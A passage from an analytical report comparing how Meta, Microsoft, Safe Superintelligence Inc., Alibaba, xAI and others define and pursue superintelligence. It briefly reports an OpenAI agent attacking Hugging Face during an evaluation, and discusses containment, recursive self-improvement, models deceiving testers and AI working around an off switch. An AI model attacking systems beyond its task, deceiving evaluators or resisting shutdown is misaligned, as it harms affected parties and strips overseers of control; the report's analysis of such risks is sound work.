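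Closing the model also weakens the letter's main promise. People can keep a copy of an open model and change how it behaves, but with a closed one they can direct the assistant only as far as Meta permits. By the argument Zuckerberg himself made in 2024, this concentrates power.

### What the laboratory has produced

In August 2025 Meta reorganised its AI division again, less than two months after creating it (Fortune, 2025). In September a live demonstration of its new display glasses failed twice. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs across its AI research divisions, though according to Fox Business it expected most of the workers to find other roles inside the company.

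Meta released Muse Spark after nine months of rebuilding and added it to its AI assistant, where it helps people plan trips, compare products and ask about what their camera sees. Version 1.1 came out in July 2026, roughly when Zuckerberg's memo had said Meta would reach the frontier, but it still trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one measure of coding, according to Fortune (2026). On 12 October Meta released two more models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) calls "our most capable models to date".

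The product closest to what the letter describes is an agent, also called Muse, which Meta launched for adults on 8 September 2026. Users who connect it to their email, calendar and bank accounts can have it fill in forms, make reservations and pay bills. At Meta's developer conference that month, Zuckerberg said he expected Muse "to grow into the personal superintelligence that billions of people" would use (*Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence*, 2026), which implies that it isn't one yet.

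Muse's early user figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. More than 500,000 people used Muse in its first week, and on stage Zuckerberg said "millions" had tried it. Some weeks after the launch, internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed more than 3 million people giving it at least one prompt a week. On 21 October Zuckerberg announced that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). He told analysts that about a quarter of those who had created a Muse used it daily, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. That is about 2.5 million people, a strong start for an agent that asks for access to a bank account but very few compared with the 3.4 billion who were using Meta's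 apps each day in 2025.

### A consumer strategy under a grander name?

Many observers thought "superintelligence" was too grand a word for Meta's plan. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, found the mission "strangely small" beside the ambitions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and wrote that Zuckerberg seemed to want people "to make better Reels", Instagram's short videos. She wondered why he didn't at least mention curing cancer. In the letter, Zuckerberg does say he expects superintelligence to speed up human progress generally, but he gives the idea only a sentence. Financial analysts made a similar point with less scorn, telling Fortune that investors cared about better products, more engagement and more advertising, and that superintelligent models would be a means to those ends.

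Zuckerberg's own presentation supports them. When he explained to investors how the AI work would help the business, he listed advertising first, then more engaging feeds, business messaging, the assistant and devices. Meta intends to keep Muse free for most people, take a share of the purchases they make through it and charge heavy users. Zuckerberg expects it to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, which by his estimate earn a few hundred dollars per user a year.

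The size of Meta's spending is the main evidence that Zuckerberg wants more than a better assistant. It shows that he is serious, but it doesn't settle what he is pursuing. Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026. In July, Meta (2026) reported that its second-quarter revenue had risen 28%, while its costs had risen 55% and its operating income had fallen 8%. A company that only wanted a good assistant could have rented someone else's model, but renting one for billions of users would also be expensive and would leave Meta dependent on a competitor. Zuckerberg has also spent heavily on a vision before. Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual-reality headsets and glasses, has lost more than $85 billion since 2021.

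Zuckerberg argues that Meta is better than any other company at putting a new technology in front of billions of people, and that broad access is the best protection against a future in which a few institutions decide what superintelligence is for. In July 2026, a day after attacking OpenAI and Anthropic for hoarding information, he told analysts that within five years billions of people would almost certainly have "a personal agent that understands your goals", according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents*. The forecast is plausible, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence. The argument about power is better, but it holds only to the extent that users control their agents. Meta has promised a version of Muse whose contents even Meta can't see, which would protect users' privacy but give them no say in how the model behaves.

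The distinction Zuckerberg drew between Meta and companies that aim to automate work has also become less clear. On 28 September 2026, Meta (2026) announced an enterprise platform, with its own executive, to help businesses use AI. Two weeks later it was promoting Muse Wonder for "personal and professional" tasks.

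## Is Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" a different goal?

On 6 November 2025, just over three months after Zuckerberg's letter, Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the team would build "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very capable AI that is mostly specific to one domain, has limited autonomy and stays under human control. Until 28 October, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had not allowed it to pursue AGI.

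### What the contract with OpenAI allowed

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. It could use OpenAI's models in its products and sell them to its cloud customers. But the agreement barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. The cap was set in FLOPS, a measure of computation used as a proxy for the total computing power behind a model. More computing power generally makes a more capable model, so the cap kept Microsoft's own models behind OpenAI's. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told Fortune.

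The contract also had an AGI clause. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived. Microsoft would then keep the models it already had but might lose access to newer ones. The same could happen once the technology reached a set level of profit. Willison, who has traced the clause's history, quotes a news report that the contract's test of AGI was $100 billion in profits, the maximum total to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

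This is an odd definition of intelligence, since a system could match people at every task and still fail to meet it by earning too little. It makes sense in a contract, though, because Microsoft would keep access to new models at least until OpenAI had the means to pay its early investors everything they were due.

On 28 October 2025 the two companies announced new terms, which Microsoft (2025) listed:

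- Microsoft may "independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties".
- If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared it, a computing cap still applies, but one "significantly larger" than the systems behind the leading models of the day.
- An independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
- Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI. It keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first.

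Microsoft also kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, so it now competes with a company it partly owns. In April 2026 the companies dropped the AGI clause. According to The Decoder, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032 however far the technology advances, and no longer stands to lose anything if OpenAI calls a model AGI.

The timing suggests that Microsoft sought independence before it adopted the humanist framing. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft AI had been working towards "self-sufficiency" for about a year, and that it formed the new team once the contract allowed. Goldman and Kahn described Microsoft as the latest company to "rebrand" its advanced AI work as a drive for superintelligence, and said the label was "better marketing than science".

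### What Suleyman proposed

Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, set out the idea in his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). He used "superintelligence" in its ordinary sense. He added that a superintelligence would probably keep improving because it could learn how to learn, so people would have to contain and align it "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part, and there would also be "bad actors" and "crazy garage tinkerers" to deal with.

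He wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had "a reassuring answer" on how to guarantee that such a system would be safe. He invited anyone who found this overdramatic to rebut him.

OpenAI had admitted much the same in 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team to solve the problem. Suleyman instead proposed building systems that he expected to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". They would be "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", begin from a particular social need and have "real restrictions on autonomy". People would stay in charge of "a subordinate, controllable AI", and the order of priorities would be "proactively avoiding harm and then accelerating".

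In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reported that he accepted that developers will have to give up some capability so that people can keep control. One example was that people need to be able to control models in language they understand, but the models themselves work in long columns of numbers.

The essay is less firm than this outline suggests. The phrase "tend towards" commits Microsoft to very little. Suleyman promised the benefits of science "without the 'uncontrollable risks' part", but near the end he only hoped to "avoid some of the risks". He had already said that nobody knows how to contain a superintelligence, so he could not support a stronger claim.

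His three examples, medicine, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone, are also broader than "domain specific" implies. The companion would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, which is a very general job and close to what Zuckerberg called personal superintelligence. The energy example ranges from lighter batteries to carbon removal and fusion power, which covers a good part of physics and chemistry.

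The team's recruitment page, *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025), listed openings in pre-training, post-training, multimodal work, infrastructure and products, departments that any laboratory building general models has. It listed none in medicine or energy.

The essay is hardest to reconcile with what Suleyman said in an interview about it. In the essay, he argues that containment can never be finished because the system keeps improving itself. But in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, he said that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". He might answer that engineers can supervise self-improvement in a laboratory and still release only limited systems, and he did call the balance "a difficult one to manage". He also promised to halt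 any system that threatened to run away, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reported. But limits on the released product don't address the danger he described, which arises while the system is improving itself.

### The diagnosis system

Suleyman's main evidence was medical. He wrote that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system had reached 85% on the diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, while "Human doctors max out at about 20%". Microsoft had announced the result in June 2025 in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which put the system's success rate at more than four times that of a group of experienced physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) gives the details.

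Nori and colleagues turned 304 consecutive cases that the journal published between 2017 and 2025 into interactive diagnostic exercises. The participant, a doctor or an AI system, reads two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the participant asks for it. If a participant orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the model makes up a plausible result, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the participant was on the wrong track. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment. The researchers also estimated what each participant's tests would cost at American prices.

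MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that make one language model act as a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to unnecessary spending and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, attributed the illness to an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and the panel confirmed this at a cost of $795.

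| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, standard | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked by text chat on the 56 most recent cases, which the developers did not look at while building the system, and spent about 12 minutes on each. They were not allowed to use search engines, AI or any other online source of medical information, because they could have found the published answers.

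That precaution was reasonable, but it meant the doctors worked under restrictions no clinic would impose. A family doctor normally looks things up, asks colleagues and sends baffling cases to specialists. The journal also chooses these cases partly for their difficulty. Every patient in the set was ill, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

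Suleyman's summary contains two mistakes that exaggerate an impressive result. The 20% was the doctors' average, and the best reached 41%. He also wrote that doctors "need to order many more expensive tests", but the version of MAI-DxO that reached 85% spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors. That version was still cheaper per correct diagnosis, at about $8,400 against $14,900, and the budget version beat the doctors on both accuracy and cost.

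The example also fits Suleyman's argument poorly because his best evidence for domain-specific superintelligence was a general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, that Microsoft had instructed to behave like a panel of doctors. With a short prompt and no panel, o3 already scored 78.6%. The panel mainly saved money with o3, though it raised the accuracy of weaker models considerably, and the average gain across all the models was 11 percentage points. Nori and colleagues attribute the lead over doctors to the best models' breadth, their "polymathic ability to reason across specialties", which combines a generalist's range with a specialist's depth.

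### Can a superintelligence stay in one domain?

Bob Rogers, a co-founder of BeeKeeper AI, raised the main objection in The Deep View's *Tech firms forge ahead on superintelligence*. He thought "domain-specific superintelligence" might be an oxymoron, because superintelligence by definition isn't confined to a niche and perhaps can't be contained, and good purpose-built AI isn't superintelligence.

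Rogers is right about the word by Bostrom's definition, which requires breadth, but Suleyman could drop the name and keep his plan. AlphaFold is superhuman at its one task, and nobody has had to worry about containing it. Much of what people hope to get from superintelligence is answers to particular problems, such as a drug for a given disease or a cheaper battery. The best argument for Microsoft's position is that if a collection of narrow systems could supply those answers, it would be sensible to build them first and leave the general machine until somebody knows how to control it.

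Microsoft's plan for a series of domain-specific systems depends on the problems being as narrow as AlphaFold's, which is to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Diagnosis is broader, because the decisive fact may be where a patient travelled or what the patient drank, and MAI-DxO's record suggests that a model diagnoses better when it has learned about nearly everything. If the same is true of law or engineering, Microsoft's systems will be general models restricted to particular jobs.

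Restricting a system's job still helps. A system that can only ask questions and recommend tests to a doctor has far fewer ways to do damage than an agent with internet access and somebody's bank details, and developers can limit what a system can reach without first solving alignment. But these limits are a form of containment, and Suleyman himself thinks nobody can yet guarantee containment of a system cleverer than the people guarding it. Rogers made the same point when he said that machines smarter than people could work around an off switch if they were determined to.

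Nor does a narrow task guarantee narrow behaviour. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face had only an evaluation to complete.

Microsoft's interest in controllable AI is more believable because it has a commercial reason to want it. Albergotti thought Microsoft's customers weren't asking for superintelligence and "would be happy with average intelligence with superhuman reliability", because a business can't hand important work to software that behaves unpredictably. But a company that builds controllable AI can't make its rivals do the same. Suleyman acknowledged this in the essay, describing a "collective action problem" in which less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster. He said that overcoming it would take coordination between companies and governments.

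### What Microsoft has built since

In March 2026 Microsoft reorganised its AI work, and Suleyman gave up day-to-day charge of Copilot, its assistant, to concentrate on superintelligence. *Announcing Copilot leadership update* contains the memos that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, sent to staff. Nadella wanted models with "real product impact", measured by test scores, lower running costs and progress at the frontier. Suleyman promised "world class models for Microsoft over the next 5 years", from which the company would make versions tuned for business customers, and wrote of "Superintelligence that delivers a transformative, positive impact for millions of people". Nadella mentioned human control, but neither memo confined the work to particular domains.

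GeekWire reported that Microsoft was also hiring well-known researchers for the team that month, including Ali Farhadi, who had just left as head of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and several of his colleagues. By August Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) described a plan to build the company's own frontier models and then tune them for specific industries, with self-sufficiency as the long-term mission.

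Suleyman's public targets were just as general. In April he told Bloomberg that "We must deliver the absolute frontier", and Microsoft aimed to reach the state of the art in text, images and audio by 2027 (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027*, 2026). In June Microsoft released seven models for reasoning, coding, transcription, voice and images, which Suleyman called "the basic building blocks of a superintelligence" (Jungco, *Microsoft AI CEO*, 2026). The reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, was trained with an emphasis on code, mathematics, science and logic.

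Microsoft had put independence ahead of speed in building its own models. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* states that the company trains from scratch and does not distill from other laboratories, which would mean training its models on the outputs of stronger ones. Semafor noted that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek had used distillation to make free versions of the leading American models. Refusing to distill makes catching up slower, but it means that Microsoft's models are not derived from OpenAI's.

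The clearest domain-specific project, announced the same month, is a health model that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, are building on the clinic's patient records and other clinical data. The clinic will own the model and test it on its own wards before other hospitals can use it. Mayo Clinic contrasted it with "general-purpose AI models". The title of Microsoft AI's October post, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), shows that medicine also remains a declared goal.

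In practice Microsoft builds general models first and specialises some of them afterwards. This reverses the order in Suleyman's essay, where he wrote that humanist superintelligence "begins rooted in specific societal challenges", but it is what one would expect if breadth makes a model good at medicine. OpenAI does roughly the same, so the two companies' goals mostly no longer differ in the domains they cover.

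Microsoft has retained more of its promise that AI will be subordinate. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its models, which Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened to public consultation. The code would require Microsoft's AI never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). A model that broke the code while completing a task would count as having failed. This rule addresses the kind of cheating done by the agent in the Hugging Face attack.

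*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027 onwards, so it did not govern anything Microsoft had released by then. A rule against resisting shutdown is also only as effective as the training that instils it, and the essay's admission about alignment applies here too. Anthropic published a similar document for its Claude models years earlier.

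By late 2026 the team was close to the frontier but not at it. On 15 October Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), of which 80 billion are active at a time. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), Suleyman told staff that it beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of how well a model predicts patterns in information, and that Microsoft had used a quarter of the computing power. Ehsan's *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (2026) also reported the claim about computing power.

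If the comparison is right, Microsoft had become very efficient at the first stage of training a year after the contract stopped capping its training. But a base model still needs further training before it is a product, and OpenAI had already moved on from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra.

On 17 November Microsoft released seven more models, for uses including coding, cyber-defence and images. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 achieves 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. The release fits Suleyman's earlier estimate to Axios that the team would need a "good year or two" to produce frontier models.

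He had said that sacrificing capability for control would be necessary, but that sacrifice is harder to see in these models. Microsoft gave up a little capability in MAI Code 2, but it offered customers a lower price in return. The announcement describes the mission as building "the very best models in the world", a goal that OpenAI or Meta could adopt unchanged.

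## What did Safe Superintelligence Inc. and other developers declare?

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) promised to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence, whereas OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all sell products while they work towards one. Ilya Sutskever announced SSI on 19 June 2024, about a month after he left OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that his co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple.

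### One goal and one product

The founding statement on Safe Superintelligence's website opens with "Superintelligence is within reach". It describes the company as the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A straight shot means working directly towards superintelligence without releasing products on the way. The founders wrote that their business model would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

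SSI can follow both of these plans only while safety research keeps pace with its work on capabilities. If safety research fell behind, the company would have to slow that work. The founders didn't explain how they would notice such a lag or who outside the company could check for it, and they didn't define superintelligence.

Sutskever was clearer about "safe", by which he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. Internet companies use "trust and safety" to mean moderating what users post, whereas nuclear safety concerns rare accidents with enormous consequences. The comparison doesn't entirely favour SSI. Nuclear engineers ran small test reactors before large ones, and government inspectors can enter a plant, but SSI has published nothing about its research that an outsider could inspect.

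Investors valued SSI at billions of dollars before it had shown the public anything. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). In April 2025, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Nvidia had joined the venture capital firms behind SSI. That round raised $2 billion, a quarter of it from the firm Greenoaks, and valued SSI at $32 billion, according to Computing's *Alphabet and Nvidia back Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence*. The valuation had risen more than sixfold in seven months. Investors were backing the company mainly because of Sutskever, who had helped create several of the methods behind modern AI.

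Meta then tried to buy the company. Sutskever later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "I said no. But my former cofounder in some sense said yes." Gross, SSI's chief executive, left for Meta on 29 June 2025, the day before Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president. Sutskever told staff and investors that SSI would stay independent and that "we know what to do", according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*.

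Patel asked Sutskever why Gross, SSI's chief executive, would leave if the company was making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that the move had brought Gross "a lot of near-term liquidity", meaning cash, and that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta. The cash explains why a founder might sell, but the departure is still some evidence, though not much, that Gross doubted SSI would reach superintelligence first. A founder who expected that would have been giving up far more than Meta could pay.

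### The case for a straight shot

In an interview with Patel on 25 November 2025, Sutskever gave his fullest defence of the straight shot and also expressed doubts about it. His defence was mostly about incentives. He argued that a company with customers has to join the "rat race", which forces it to make difficult trade-offs. He had seen one such trade-off at OpenAI, where his Superalignment team did not get all the computing power it had been promised. In a laboratory with nothing to sell, product launches don't compete with safety research for computers and staff.

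SSI had raised $3 billion by then, little compared with its rivals' budgets, but Sutskever argued that having no products also let it spend more of its money on research. He said rivals use much of their computing to run finished models for customers and need large staffs to build and sell product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

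Sutskever answered that OpenAI spreads its spending over many more lines of work, and that proving an idea doesn't require a very large amount of computing. AlexNet, the image-recognition system he helped to build in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips for any experiment. He conceded that much more computing helps a company that wants to build the best system. His examples show persuasively that a method can be discovered with modest computing, but SSI had promised a product, which also requires computing on a large scale.

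He also has a technical reason for developing safety and capability together. He thinks today's models generalise badly, meaning that they cope poorly with situations unlike those in their training. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without a teacher scoring every move, and no AI system learns as much from so little practice and feedback. He suggested that alignment may be difficult for the same reason, because a model's grasp of human values and its ability to act on them are both fragile. If he is right, a discovery that improved generalisation would make AI both more capable and easier to trust.

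That would give some concrete meaning to the founders' phrase about approaching safety and capabilities "in tandem". But it is a conjecture, and Sutskever called the questions behind it "still unanswerable". Better generalisation would also help a system pursue any wrong goal it had acquired, and a system that understood human values perfectly might still have different goals.

### The case against

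Supporters of iterative deployment think that developers learn how systems fail only by watching people use them, and that society needs time to adapt. Patel defended the first point by saying he couldn't think of another field of engineering that had made its products safer mostly by thinking about how to make them safe. He said aeroplanes crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find, because people used both, noticed the failures and corrected them. With superintelligence, he added, much of the danger might come from how people use it, which nobody knows how to foresee.

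Engineers can study the wreckage of a crash and change the next aeroplane. The analogy extends to AI only if people survive the failures and the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. Testers learn little about a model that can deceive them by studying one too weak to do so. Developers also learn from evaluations, not just from customers, as when OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

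But these objections give little support to SSI's approach. If strong systems fail in new ways, a laboratory that has released nothing will be as surprised as any other, and it will have had less practice at handling failures. The better argument for SSI's secrecy is that it slows rivals. Sutskever expects that when one company releases a new kind of AI, the others won't know how it works but will know that "something different is possible", and will start trying to work it out. He was describing competition rather than defending secrecy, but his point supports releasing late.

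The argument that society needs time to prepare is harder for SSI to answer. People can't prepare for a technology they have never seen, and with a straight shot to superintelligence they would first see it when it was already extremely powerful. Sutskever had come to find this argument persuasive.

### What Sutskever changed in November 2025

Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot. "Maybe," Sutskever replied. He saw a lot of merit in it, but said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because there was value in "the best and most powerful AI being out there impacting the world".

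His reason for the second was that showing people AI works better than making arguments about it. A person who reads an essay about powerful AI thinks it interesting, but seeing an AI do the things in the essay is "incomparable". He compared the difficulty of imagining powerful AI to that of imagining being old and frail. People can discuss it, but then they return to a life in which they are neither. He thought most people who work on AI can't imagine its future power either. "You've got to be showing the thing," he said. He said he had changed his mind about this over the past year, and that the change "may back-propagate into the plans of our company".

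He also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the only question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door". This narrows the disagreement with OpenAI but doesn't end it, because the dispute was always about how capable a system should be when the public first uses it. A gradual release that starts near superintelligence leaves much less time to adjust than one that started with ChatGPT.

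In the same interview Sutskever gave the definition that the founding statement lacks. He thinks the term "AGI" has misled people. A human being wouldn't count as an AGI, he argued, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to learn on the job. He compared the system he has in mind to "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", who knows little but could become a programmer or a doctor. Patel restated this as a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that can already do them all, and Sutskever agreed.

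Such a system wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition when released, because it would not yet outdo the best people at anything except learning. But it could meet the definition soon afterward. Patel pointed out that copies of it could do different jobs at the same time and pool what they learned, which people can't do. The combined system might then become superintelligent without recursive self-improvement.

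The definition makes it much harder for SSI to promise safety. If the system does most of its learning after release, SSI can't fully test beforehand what it will become. Sutskever accepted that deployment would involve "some kind of a learning trial-and-error period", which is close to the argument for iterative deployment that his company was founded to avoid.

Sutskever's ideas for making the system safe were tentative. He most favored an AI that cares about sentient life, which he thought might be easier to build than one that cares only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this might be a poor way to keep humans in charge, and Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He also thought many narrow superintelligent AIs could be useful, an idea close to what Suleyman had proposed for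 Microsoft nineteen days earlier. He wanted a cap on the power of the most powerful superintelligence, though he wasn't sure how to impose one. In 2026 he signed an open letter on pacing, the deliberate control of how fast frontier AI develops.

Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. SSI's founding statement described superintelligence as "within reach", and in the summer of 2025 he said the company knew what to do. By November he was saying of the system he expected, "The 'It' we don't know how to build." These statements could both be true if SSI knew which research to do but not what the result would be. He told Patel much the same, that he had some promising ideas and wanted to see whether they were right. That is a reasonable way to run a laboratory, but a much weaker claim than the one in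 the founding statement.

### SSI in 2026

On 27 July 2026 SSI announced that Nvidia had invested an undisclosed but "substantial" amount and would give it access to its newest computers, the Vera Rubin systems. NVIDIA (2026) stated that this would increase SSI's computing by an order of magnitude, and SSI promised on X that the increase would come within 12 months. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, noted that SSI still had no product and no revenue. The announcement repeated the phrase "one goal and one product", so the official plan had not changed, despite what Sutskever had conceded to Patel.

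The tenfold increase fits his earlier remark that small computers are enough to find a research idea but large ones are needed to exploit it. It also suggests that SSI thinks it has found one. Nvidia said it invested after "rare access" to SSI's research, which is the closest thing to outside confirmation, but Nvidia sells the computers and so isn't a neutral judge. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the investment at about $5 billion and said SSI would probably repay it by buying Nvidia's chips. In September 2025, Nvidia had already signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's data centres "on the path to deploying superintelligence" (NVIDIA, 2025).

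In August 2026 Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, an SSI investor, said the company was about to launch its first model. Globes reported experts' speculation that the model could keep learning as it read by updating its own parameters, which other developers had not achieved. No launch followed. In the autumn FutureSearch put the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 at 8%. It gave a 42% chance to complete silence until the end of 2028, which it considered the most likely single outcome.

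Globes also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If so, SSI is less insulated from commercial pressure than its founders promised. Having no customers removes one source of that pressure, but its investors will eventually want their money back.

### SoftBank, Alibaba and xAI

In 2024, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank called for an AI ten thousand times wiser than people. At the shareholders' meeting on 27 June 2025, he said he wanted SoftBank to become the largest platform provider for artificial superintelligence within ten years. He wanted it to follow the example of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which dominate the markets that others depend on. SoftBank had by then agreed to put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Son left building superintelligence mostly to the companies he finances.

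Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, trains AI models, including the widely used Qwen family. In February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company's foremost goal was AGI. On 24 September, at Alibaba's Apsara conference in Hangzhou, he said that AGI was now a certainty and only a starting point. He said the end point was artificial superintelligence, which he defined as AI that improves itself and surpasses people in every area.

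Wu divided the route into three stages:

- AI learns from people, by absorbing the written record of human knowledge. He thought this had already happened.
- AI acts on its own to help people, by using tools and writing software. He placed the industry here.
- AI connects to raw data from the physical world, learns from it without human teachers and comes to surpass people.

He said AGI would free people from most of their everyday work, while superintelligence could produce "super scientists" able to cure diseases and invent materials. He also said Alibaba would give its models away openly, earn money from the cloud computing they run on, and add to an existing plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on infrastructure over three years.

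Wu's definition includes self-improvement, so his declaration commits more plainly than the others to the process that Wang and his co-authors had warned about. Wu said he was optimistic about how people would live with such systems, but he offered no plan for controlling them.

Elon Musk had said xAI's goal was AGI, but in June 2025 he told young founders at an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator that "digital superintelligence" might arrive that year and, if not, would certainly arrive in 2026. He defined it as AI "smarter than any human at anything", which is as demanding as the definition Zuckerberg gave investors a month later. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the forecast looks wrong, judging by Epoch AI's tests.

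Musk's reasons for taking part differ from Son's and Wu's. He told the founders that he had been reluctant to speed AI up, but had concluded that it would come with or without him and would rather be a participant than a spectator. Two years earlier he had signed the letter asking for a six-month halt. His safeguard is to make AI seek the truth above all, which he believes would keep it from harmful conclusions. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said he was somewhat worried about whether superintelligence would be good for humanity. He thought it probably would be, and added that even if it weren't, he would like to be alive to see it.

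### Do Google DeepMind and Anthropic have a smaller aim?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's strongest competitors, mostly avoided the word "superintelligence" in 2025. If they were aiming at something less powerful, that would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to restrict superintelligence.

On 2 April 2025 Google DeepMind published a long plan for making AGI safe. The company described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and said it could arrive within the coming years. The technical paper focused more narrowly on systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and called such systems plausible by 2030. They would be one level below superhuman on the scale of AI ability that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

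Google DeepMind's stated goal is therefore only slightly below superintelligence, and the researchers didn't expect progress to stop there. They wrote that they saw no fundamental obstacle limiting AI to human ability, and they treated more powerful systems as a serious possibility. Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, has also suggested testing for AGI by giving a system only the knowledge available in 1900 and seeing whether it arrives at relativity, as Einstein did. Few people could pass this test, and an AI that met the same standard in every science would be very close to what Bostrom meant by superintelligence.

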